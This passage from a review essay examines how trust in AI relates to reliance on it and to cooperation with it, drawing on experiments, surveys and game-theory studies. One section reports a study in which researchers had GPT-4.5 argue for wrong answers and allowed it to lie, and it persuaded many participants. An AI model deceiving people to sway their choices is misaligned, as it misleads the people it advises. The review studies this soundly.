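Other recent experiments found weaker links between trust and reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute simulator trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored the aircraft's systems, all at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation, which also offered to take over when their performance dropped.

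The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they accepted its offers. Using the automation helped them, since scores rose by about one point for every additional ten percentage points of time it was on.

Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a modest relationship. With 17, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Four trials per aviator made the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.15 or even 0.3. Ranes and colleagues also used a single total score from the questionnaire, which makes the ratings harder to interpret because Scharowski and colleagues found that it measures two factors.

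Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used a larger sample in *Personalized to Persuade* and measured cognitive and affective trust separately. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants approved or rejected this budget. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts and decided again. Depending on the chatbot's style, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

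Participants with more cognitive trust in the chatbot were more likely to follow it (β = 0.209, p = 0.040), but affective trust made no detectable difference. The coefficient for cognitive trust is adjusted for affective trust, the first decision and several other factors, so it is not directly comparable to a correlation. The two kinds of trust also shared 60% of their variance, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

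People who described themselves as more familiar with AI followed the chatbot more, even though they had less cognitive trust in it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have used its advice strategically without thinking it very competent, or may have overrated their ability to judge it. The researchers did not test either explanation.

Participants in the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues rated their trust only after making their decisions. Someone who has just followed a chatbot's advice may report more trust to make the choice look sensible, so part of the correlation could come from reliance raising trust ratings. The decision about the imaginary city also had no consequences for the people who made it.

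### Why some correlations exceed 0.9

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to an AI's answer. The researchers measured trust before each decision, so people could not adjust their rating to fit that decision. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and a group of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

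To calculate the correlations, Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the cases from all participants in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. They grouped these cases by the participant's latest trust rating and calculated the share of switches in each group. This reduced hundreds of decisions by 20 or 30 people to at most 11 averages, one for each possible trust rating. They then correlated the trust ratings with these averages, giving more weight to groups with more cases.

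An invented example shows what averaging does. Twelve people each disagree with an AI ten times, and three people have each trust rating.

| Trust rating | Switches by each of the three people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 4, 7, 10 | 7 |

Trust and switching have a correlation of 0.33 across the 12 people and 0.80 across the four row averages. One person with a trust rating of 2 switched seven times, while one with a rating of 8 switched four times. People like these lower the correlation across individuals but not the one across averages, because the others in their row cancel them out. With hundreds of people in each row and a steady upward trend, the correlation across averages could be close to 1 however much individuals differed.

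The figures of 0.80 to 0.95 therefore show that average switching rose fairly steadily with trust. They don't show how well trust predicted what a particular person would do, so comparing them with Patton's 0.15 or Warren and colleagues' 0.425 would be misleading.

Correlations based on single decisions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a strong relationship look weak. Suppose the chance of switching answers rises evenly from 20% among people with a trust rating of 0 to 80% among people with a rating of 10, and all ratings are equally common. People with the highest rating are then four times as likely to switch as people with the lowest, yet the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.38. It is this low because each decision is either a switch or not, so even someone with an 80% chance of switching will sometimes keep her answer.

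The switching rates are easier to interpret than either kind of correlation. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that they had first disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. These differences are substantial, but even doctors with low trust switched to the AI's correct diagnosis about a third of the time.

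### Differences between people and changes within one person

"People who trust an AI more rely on it more" can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean that trusting people rely on AI more than distrustful people do, or that each person relies on it more when their own trust rises.

Suppose Ana's trust in an AI rises from 3 to 5 over a month, and the share of its advice she follows rises from 60% to 80%. Ben's trust rises from 6 to 8, and his share rises from 30% to 50%. Both rely on the AI more as their trust grows. But Ben trusts it more than Ana does and follows it less, perhaps because he knows more about the subject. A researcher who compared them on any one day would conclude that trust reduces reliance.

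Patton's average of 0.15 comes from comparisons between people, so it doesn't show how much a change in one person's trust changes what that person does. Srinivasan and Thomason were interested in changes over time, but their bins mix these with differences between people. For example, someone who distrusts the AI throughout supplies many of the low-trust cases and few of the others. They acknowledge that pooling cases can give some people too much weight. But averaging each person's results first gave widely varying results, because some people had very few cases at a given level of trust.

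Researchers can isolate changes within people by subtracting each person's average trust from their ratings, and their average rate of switching from their decisions, before calculating the correlation. Ana's and Ben's data would then show the same upward trend. This trend would still not prove that trust caused the change in switching. A user who sees an AI answer three chemistry questions correctly may trust it more and also learn that it is good at chemistry. She might then follow its advice on the next chemistry question because of what she has learned, even if her general trust in it had stayed the same.

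The precondition view could be true even if a comparison between people showed little or no relationship between trust and use, because people may need different amounts of trust. Suppose Ana stops using the AI whenever her trust rating falls below 3, while Ben needs a rating of 6 because he can do more of the work himself. Both need some trust, but comparing them would mix their different thresholds.

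### Workload and lack of alternatives

People may also rely on a machine because they are too busy to do the task themselves. In Ranes and colleagues' simulator, aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted the automation's offer to take over and 15.9 when they did not. They were also more likely to turn on the automation themselves for tracking and resource management, which need constant attention, than for communications or system monitoring. If some aviators are busier than others, their reliance will differ for reasons unrelated to trust, which will weaken the correlation between trust and reliance.

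Workload can reduce checking too. Patton describes one experiment in which participants looked at the automation less when they had more to do, although their trust did not change. In another, participants looked at it less even though their trust fell. People may therefore check an AI less because they are short of time, even if they don't trust it more. The accountant might look at only 60 of the 600 invoices because her client needs the report by noon.

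A lack of alternatives has a similar effect. If a hospital requires every physician to use a system, their use of it will hardly vary, so their trust can explain little of it. Patton cites a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or cannot tell how much the automation is helping them.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

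Even people who are free to choose whether to use an AI have to compare using it with working alone. In the earlier example about checking, a person who expected 20% errors and could check each output easily gained 5 from using the AI and 2 from working alone. Someone equally trusting but more skilled might gain 7 from working alone, and so would not use the AI. Both expect the same number of errors from it, so a trust questionnaire could not explain why only one of them uses it. The choice also depends on self-confidence, which is how well people think they can do alone, and they may be wrong about that.

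Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 150 students watched a truck fill with packages on one half of a screen and had to dispatch it on time, while matching barcodes on the other half. An automatic alert signaled when the truck was full, with 86% accuracy. After trying the task with and without the alert, the students chose twice whether to have it on.

Students who never turned the alert on trusted it less than the others did, but those who turned it on twice did not trust it significantly more than those who turned it on once. This is roughly what we would expect if people need a certain amount of trust to use a machine and other things matter beyond that point. However, these were group averages and students rated their trust only after choosing, so the result does not prove this explanation. Self-confidence differed between all three groups and was highest among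 students who never used the alert. The gap between self-confidence and trust followed the same order.

In the second experiment, 50 people had to find a hostile ship among several on a screen and work out whether it was hunting or following them. An automatic aid highlighted suspicious ships. Participants were right 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, but neither correlation was statistically significant. Some participants with high trust and little self-confidence never turned the aid on. People who did badly alone were no more likely to use it than those who did well, which fits Hoff and Bashir's suggestion that users often cannot tell how much a machine is helping.

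The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and varied the number of ships. Across all versions, use of the aid correlated at 0.12 with trust, -0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference was clearest among the 41 participants who could choose whether to use the aid, first with two ships and then with 15.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials with the aid on | 45% | about 70% |
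| Average trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 |

As the task became harder, people lost confidence in themselves and relied on the aid much more, but they didn't trust it more. When Patton took the number of ships into account, self-confidence still predicted who used the aid, but trust no longer did.

Self-confidence still did not predict use strongly. Trust minus self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variance in use, and self-confidence alone explained slightly less. Patton also cites a 2019 experiment by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer, which found that trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Their participants always had the aid and decided only whether to follow it, whereas Patton's participants decided whether to turn it on. Self-confidence may matter more when people decide whether to use a machine at all than when they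 decide whether to accept its recommendations.

Participants in all three of Patton's experiments had to work with the automation before they could choose whether to use it. Patton points out that this differs from a self-driving car, which people who do not trust it may never turn on. Even participants who would have refused to try the ship-finding aid had used it before they could turn it off, and their trust ratings reflected that experience.

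## People who rely on AI they say they distrust

The clearest evidence that collaboration doesn't require trust would come from people who rely on an AI they say they distrust. A weak correlation between trust and reliance suggests that such people exist, but it doesn't identify them. Some experimenters have tried to create such cases by giving people an AI that keeps making mistakes. Other researchers have asked students and software developers about the AI they already use.

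### An adviser that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the correct answers are surprising. For example, the water level in a pool falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. Participants got only about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

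Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the instructions, they did not tell participants that the advisor was an AI, but they warned that it might not always be correct. After each conversation, which took just over a minute on average, participants answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

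The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In Experiment 1, which had 123 psychology students, the adviser argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of these conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so anyone who ended up agreeing with it had switched. In that conversation it argued for the right answer with about half of the participants in each group, including the group with the "always-wrong" adviser.

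In the final conversation, 95% of participants with the always-right adviser followed it, compared with 80% of those with the half-right adviser and 61% of those with the always-wrong one. Participants then rated their adviser from 1 to 7. The always-wrong adviser scored 5.6 for how often it said things that were wrong. It scored 2.5 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. Most participants with the always-wrong adviser therefore followed it even though, as a group, they considered it unreliable.

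They could learn this only because the screen showed them the correct answers. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. They followed the always-wrong adviser 89% of the time and the always-right one 90% of the time, and their reliability ratings for the two (3.9 and 4.5) did not differ significantly. These students relied on a bad adviser but did not distrust it much, so their behavior is not evidence that people rely on AI despite distrust.

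### Why the rate fell from 61% to 21%

The abstract of the same paper gives a much lower figure, with participants following the always-wrong adviser only 21% of the time. This figure comes from Experiment 3, which had 420 students. Their final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas the first two experiments ended with a question participants had been very unsure about. The adviser in Experiment 3 always argued for the wrong answer to that final question.

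| Final question | Participants saw correct answers | Followed always-right adviser | Followed always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The correct answer they were surest of (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The correct answer they were surest of (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

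This supports a rival explanation of the 61%. Participants in Experiment 1 may have followed the adviser because they had so little confidence in their own answer, much as Patton's participants used the ship-finding aid more when they doubted themselves. Their confidence in their answer to the final question averaged only 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people with so little confidence would change their answer by chance, because they were close to guessing. The published percentages imply that 22 of 36 people followed the always-wrong adviser, when about 14 would have switched by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about eight people.

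Earlier results from the same experiment support the same conclusion. In the fourth conversation, when participants discussed questions they felt sure about, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser gave in to it. In the next conversation, on a question they were unsure about, 61% did, although the adviser's record had not improved. In Experiment 3, where chance would account for only about 3% of switches, a rate of 21% was not significantly above chance.

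Self-doubt explains why people might give up their own answer, but not why they should prefer the adviser's. If a question has two possible answers and the adviser is always wrong, the right answer is the one it didn't give. A participant who expected the adviser to be wrong again should have kept her original answer, even if it was a guess. Those who switched must have either thought the adviser was right this time or ignored its record.

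They may have found its argument convincing. People can accept an argument from someone they distrust if each step seems right. Experiment 3 tested how much the conversation mattered by giving some participants only a one-line message stating the supposed answer. Among those who saw the correct answer after each question, 6% followed the always-wrong adviser's one-line messages, compared with 21% who followed it after a conversation. The arguments seem to have added to its influence. But participants could not check them against anything, and Jones and colleagues found that the AI nearly always made false statements when defending a wrong answer.

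Participants in Experiment 1 did not become more accurate with the AI's help. Across all three groups, 51% answered the final question correctly before the conversation and 47% did afterwards.

### How much the followers distrusted the adviser

The rating of 2.5 came from a question about how likely participants would be to follow the adviser's recommendations if they needed advice in a real situation. Jones and colleagues call this reliability, but the question is about an intention, so it is closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust than to Lee and See's. Participants received no reward for correct answers, so a wrong answer could hardly harm them. A student could sensibly follow the adviser's recommendation about a canoe while saying she wouldn't follow its recommendation about a medical problem.

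Participants rated the adviser after the final conversation, when they already knew whether it was right. Some had just followed its advice and got the answer wrong. They may have had a higher opinion of it when they made their choice than when they rated it a few minutes later.

The average also includes the 14 people who kept their own answer instead of following the adviser. Even if all 14 gave it the lowest rating, 1, the 22 who followed it would have averaged about 3.5, which is still below the middle of the scale. Any higher ratings from the 14 would make the followers' average lower. So at least some people followed an adviser they had rated below the midpoint. The published averages in Kural and colleagues' study could not establish this about its participants. It may be that none of the followers rated the adviser at 1, but Jones and colleagues have published their data, so other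 researchers can count how many did.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using participants who were adults recruited online. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they see mistakes. But participants rated the adviser only at the end, so the early result shows high reliance and doesn't directly measure trust. Participants may already have trusted AI from using other chatbots, or they may have found GPT-5's longer, more mathematical messages persuasive.

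Participants also followed an AI more often than human advisers who were rated more reliable, though the differences were small. Human advisers who had always been right scored 4.3 for reliability, and participants followed them 51% of the time. An AI that had been right half the time scored 4.0, but participants followed it 55% of the time. Within the AI group, higher ratings did accompany greater reliance. The AI that had always been right scored 5.4 and had a success rate of 90%.

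### Faulty robots

An earlier study, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem et al., 2015), found something similar with robots. People visited a home with a companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. Visitors considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether they could undo the result.

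The stakes seemed higher in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. A robot guided 26 participants to a room, and guided half of them badly. A fire alarm then went off and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. The robot's bad performance did not stop people from following it, but those who had seen it get lost may still have trusted it in an emergency, especially if they thought emergencies were its real job.

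People in a laboratory may also assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt or destroy anything important. A visitor who pours juice on a plant because she trusts the experimenters is not relying on the robot's judgement. This explanation is harder to rule out in studies of robots in a staged home than in studies of AI that people use for their own work.

Recent reviewers have found few experiments that could settle how reliance changes when people lose trust in AI. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed participants to AI errors. In that 2024 experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. This is hard to interpret because, as with Kural and colleagues' two scales, the units differ. If trust falls from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale and reliance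 falls from 70% of decisions to 60%, it isn't clear which has fallen further.

### Students who prefer not to ask a person

People outside experiments may use an AI they distrust because the alternative is unpleasant. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering topics, some written by people and some by AI, and said which they preferred and why. Some explanations were wrong, and in one round the researchers swapped the labels, so AI explanations appeared to come from people.

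The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people knew the subject and had seen where students struggle. But the students said they often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They said AI tended to invent facts, reason shallowly and get math wrong, but they used it because it was always available and would not judge them. One student called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

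A student who dreads asking a teaching assistant for help may use an AI instead, even if she expects it to make many mistakes. Her dread can push her to use it, much as an employer's penalty for refusing to use AI can push a worker. Making the AI more accurate would raise her trust but might hardly change how often she used it. She might use it less if the course let her ask a teaching assistant questions anonymously.

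One student explained that they knew AI makes mistakes, "but I can check it privately without anyone judging me". This could mean consulting the AI in private, which would be reliance despite low trust. It could also mean verifying the AI's answers in private, in which case the student would be relying partly on whatever they used to verify them.

Pal and colleagues describe a systematic separation between trust and reliance, but eight interviews are too few to establish one. All eight students came from one field, and the paper doesn't report how many gave each reason. The students described their own use of AI, and nobody recorded it. The paper also mainly compares trust in people with trust in AI. A student can trust an instructor more than a chatbot and still trust the chatbot enough to use it, particularly for topics that involve no mathematics.

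### What developers say about use and trust

Surveys can show how common it is for people to use AI they distrust, if the same people answer questions about both use and trust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys software developers every year. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow.

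| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% in 2025. But the 2025 survey asked a different question. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of developers in 2025 distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. (ADTmag also quotes a 2025 trust figure of 29% from Stack Overflow's own analysis.) A developer who tests all AI-written code might have said in 2025 that she distrusted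 its accuracy and in 2026 that she trusts it when she can verify the output, without having changed her opinion or her habits.

Developers most often answered that they trust AI only when they can easily verify its output. It is doubtful that this is trust, since it doesn't meet Mayer and colleagues' definition. Excluding this answer lowers the share of developers with some trust in AI from 87% to 39%. Only 6.6% said they would trust AI with important decisions at work.

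Developers' use of AI is much less ambiguous. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). In 2026, 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents did so every day (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). Developers used AI mainly to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. This may be because developers prefer to use AI where they can recognize a mistake, although the stakes are also higher in systems that customers depend on.

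These respondents are not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question about using AI changed in 2026, from use in one's "development process" to use in one's "role at work".

### Whether the users are the distrusters

In 2025, 79% of developers used AI and 46% distrusted its accuracy. These figures add up to 125%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of developers used AI and distrusted its accuracy. The share could be as high as 46%.

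The same calculation doesn't show how many of the heaviest users distrust AI. ADTmag reports that 47% of respondents used AI daily in 2025. Adding the 46% who distrusted it gives only 93%, so it's possible that no daily users distrusted AI, but also that almost all of them did.

A smaller survey about learning gives more direct evidence. Stack Overflow (2026) found that lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, named by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Many respondents therefore use AI every day even though they consider their own lack of trust an obstacle. Daily users named it less often than weekly users, which fits the view that trust encourages use, though using AI more may also lead people to trust it more.

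In the main 2026 survey, 1,754 people said they did not trust AI for most work tasks. Most of them probably use it, since people who don't use AI could choose a separate answer, and only 74 did. But they may still trust it for a few tasks. A developer might let AI write test data and nothing else. She would be using AI only where she trusts it, as the precondition view predicts.

Some of these developers may also have had no choice about using AI. Developers who chose a coding assistant and developers whose employers require one would give the same answer to a question about using AI in their role at work. Those who are required to use it would not be counterexamples to the claim that voluntary use requires trust. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask respondents whether they could stop using AI without consequences, then compare trust and use among those who could.

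### Whether they check

Developers who distrust AI might use it safely by checking its output. In the 2026 survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but people may value citations without opening them. Sixteen percent said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the sources of AI answers, while 64% were visiting less often for simple questions. These figures don't measure how many developers check code by running it, which is often quicker than reading about it.

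*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two large collections of chatbot conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one recorded with users' consent. It examined 368,644 user replies to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

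An AI model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as checking or challenging. Nobody measured how many such replies it missed. The 28.7% also includes some very weak checks, such as asking "Are you sure?" of the same system that may have made the mistake, or saying the answer is wrong, which a user may do without looking anything up. Users often had little to inspect. Nearly a third of the chatbots' answers in these cases appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address.

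The records also don't show any checks that users made outside the conversation. An accountant who confirms the chatbot's figure in her ledger and moves on to her next question would count as accepting the answer, and so would a user who believed it without checking. The records contain no trust ratings that could distinguish the two.

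## Cooperation with AI when interests conflict

AI systems that act on someone's behalf can have interests that conflict with those of the other people they meet. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) describes two cars, one of which might be self-driving, approaching a narrow gap left by a broken-down truck. If both cars slow down, both get past safely. If only one slows down, the other can push through without losing time. If neither does, both have to stop.

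### The prisoner's dilemma and the index of cooperation

This situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) gives an example in which each player receives $3 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $4 and the cooperator $1.

The conflict can be stronger or weaker, depending on the payoffs. In 1967, Anatol Rapoport proposed an index of cooperation to measure this:

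index = (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*)

*R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The index, (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*), lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean more conflict. Here it is (3 − 2)/(4 − 1), or .33. If mutual cooperation paid $3.90 and mutual defection $1.10, the index would be .93, because a player would gain only ten cents by defecting.

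Trust should matter more when interests conflict than when an AI merely gives advice. The accountant can check a chatbot's figure against her ledger before she uses it, but a player in a single-round game has to choose before she knows her partner's move. She also can't retaliate in a later round, as Axelrod's tit-for-tat players could, so she has to rely on what she expects from a partner who would gain by exploiting her.

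A player who expects her partner to cooperate still has no selfish reason to cooperate herself, since she earns a dollar more by defecting whatever her partner does. Trust can lead her to cooperate only if she also wants something else, such as a fair result. If she will cooperate only with someone who does the same, she also needs to trust her partner to cooperate.

### Trust and cooperation between people

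Balliet and Van Lange combined 212 correlations between trust and cooperation in social dilemmas, from studies conducted between 1960 and 2011. Some researchers measured trust as an expectation, by asking participants what they thought their partner would choose. Others measured it as a disposition, for example by asking whether most people are honest.

| Measure of trust | Average correlation with cooperation | Shared variance |
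|---|---|---|
| Expectation about this partner | 0.58 | 34% |
| Disposition to trust people in general | 0.26 | 7% |

Both averages are higher than the 0.15 that Patton found between trust in automation and reliance on it. The expectation question has an advantage because it concerns the act that matters to the player.

Expectations also predicted cooperation better when the conflict was stronger. The average correlation was 0.65 in studies with stronger conflict (an index of 0.33) and 0.45 in studies with weaker conflict (an index of 0.50). The pattern remained when Balliet and Van Lange accounted for other differences between the studies, such as their age and whether participants had seen their partner's earlier moves. They found no clear pattern for dispositional trust, but they could use only 25 studies to look for one.

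These correlations do not prove that trust causes cooperation. People who intend to cooperate may assume that others are like them, and people who have just defected may say they expected the same from their partner. But the correlation was about as strong when researchers asked participants to predict their partner's choice before making their own (0.58) as when they asked afterwards (0.55). Balliet and Van Lange also cite experiments in which changing what participants expected of others changed how much they cooperated.

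### Goodwill and assurance

A player may expect another person to cooperate out of goodwill or because cooperating serves that person's own interest. Balliet and Van Lange follow the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi in calling the first expectation "trust" and the second "assurance." They illustrate assurance with a bicycle rental shop in Amsterdam that asks customers to leave something valuable behind. The owner can expect to get the bicycle back without thinking that the customer cares about him.

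By this distinction, much of what Cook, Hardin and Levi call trust is assurance. Balliet and Van Lange think arrangements like the shop's deposit work well between strangers but can prevent trust from developing in a longer relationship. They cite experiments in which incentives made people cooperate, but people trusted and cooperated less once the researchers removed the incentives.

Players' predictions of what their partner will do don't show whether they are relying on goodwill or assurance. In a single round between strangers, though, defecting always pays more, so a player who expects a person to cooperate must think that person cares about something besides the payoff. With an AI, the player may instead think its developers programmed it to cooperate. That expectation is still trust in Lee and See's sense if a wrong guess could hurt the player, but it doesn't involve goodwill or self-interest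 on the AI's part.

### People who expect an AI to cooperate and exploit it

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to be selfish, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments with participants recruited through an American online labour market. Each participant played one game for real money, with either a human or an AI, and predicted their partner's choice. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as human players had, and participants read that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

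The prisoner's dilemma paid 70 points each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, and 100 and 0 if only one player defected, which gives an index of .40. There were three other main games:

- In the trust game, the first player could stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player.
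- In Chicken, mutual defection left both players with nothing, while someone who cooperated with a defector still got 20 points.
- In the stag hunt, both players got 100 points if both cooperated. A defector got 50 whatever the partner did, and a lone cooperator got nothing.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
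| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. Participants cooperated significantly less with AI than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken and as second player in the trust game. In all three, a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Participants treated AI and humans much alike in the stag hunt and as first player in the trust game, both cases where a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating.

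With about 100 people in each group, a modest difference in expectations could have gone undetected, so the seven-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma may be real. But even then, it would explain little of the result. If 59% of participants had expected the AI to cooperate, and the cooperation rate for each prediction had stayed the same, cooperation with AI would have risen only from 36% to about 38%.

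These results suggest that trust is not sufficient for cooperation. Of the 52 people who expected the AI to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 24 defected. Second players in the trust game did not need to predict the AI's choice, because they knew it had already cooperated, but two-thirds still took the 100 points.

The behavior of such people can't show whether trust is necessary, because they did trust the AI. Karpus and colleagues call trust "a necessary but often not sufficient condition" for deciding to cooperate, but they assume that it is necessary and test only whether it is sufficient.

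The researchers suggest that people may see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, but see an AI's cooperation as the product of its programming. This explanation fits how participants felt in another game. The AI took a risk with nothing extra to gain, and players who then took everything felt less guilty than those who did the same to a human.

### Exploitation in other countries and in groups

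Americans' readiness to exploit AI may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Participants again expected similar levels of cooperation from AI and humans. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about equally often with both (41% and 42%). In the trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with an AI, compared with 34% in the United States.

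The researchers conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. Second players there cooperated less with AI than with humans (56% against 66%), and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference that small. The difference between the two countries is better supported, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 30% of the Japanese participants who expected the AI to cooperate defected, so trust was not sufficient for cooperation in Japan either.

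In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play single rounds of a game with a series of partners labelled as human or AI, most of them also labelled with a gender. Participants cooperated with AI 49% of the time and with humans 52% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Their reasons for defecting differed, however. Participants had expected their partner to cooperate in 41% of the cases where they defected against an AI, compared with 30% where they defected against a human.

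In a group, people may treat an AI no differently from a human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put participants in groups of four, each with three people and a computer player labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The label changed contributions by less than five tokens, if at all. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had given, and two of their three partners were human regardless of the label. When the computer player was labelled AI, people who reported more trust in it contributed more, but they rated their trust after the game.

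### Partners revealed to be machines

Single games leave out what people learn from a partner's behaviour. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas with bots. When people thought a bot was human, it was better than real humans at getting them to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a machine, and repeated experience of a cooperative bot did not restore it.

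Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023) point out in *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* that people cooperated equally often with supposed humans and supposed machines in the first round of that experiment. The gap developed over later rounds. Players may have distrusted the bot despite its good record, or they may have trusted it to keep cooperating and taken advantage of that. Cooperation rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

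Liefooghe and colleagues tested whether the presence of another person makes people more cooperative towards an algorithm. Their 101 participants played a long trust game in which each turn as first player began with the question "Do you trust your opponent?" They answered yes about 43% of the time when they thought the opponent was the experimenter, whom they had met by video call, and 23% of the time when they thought it was an algorithm. When the opponent was an algorithm and the experimenter was present online, they answered yes 30% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates.

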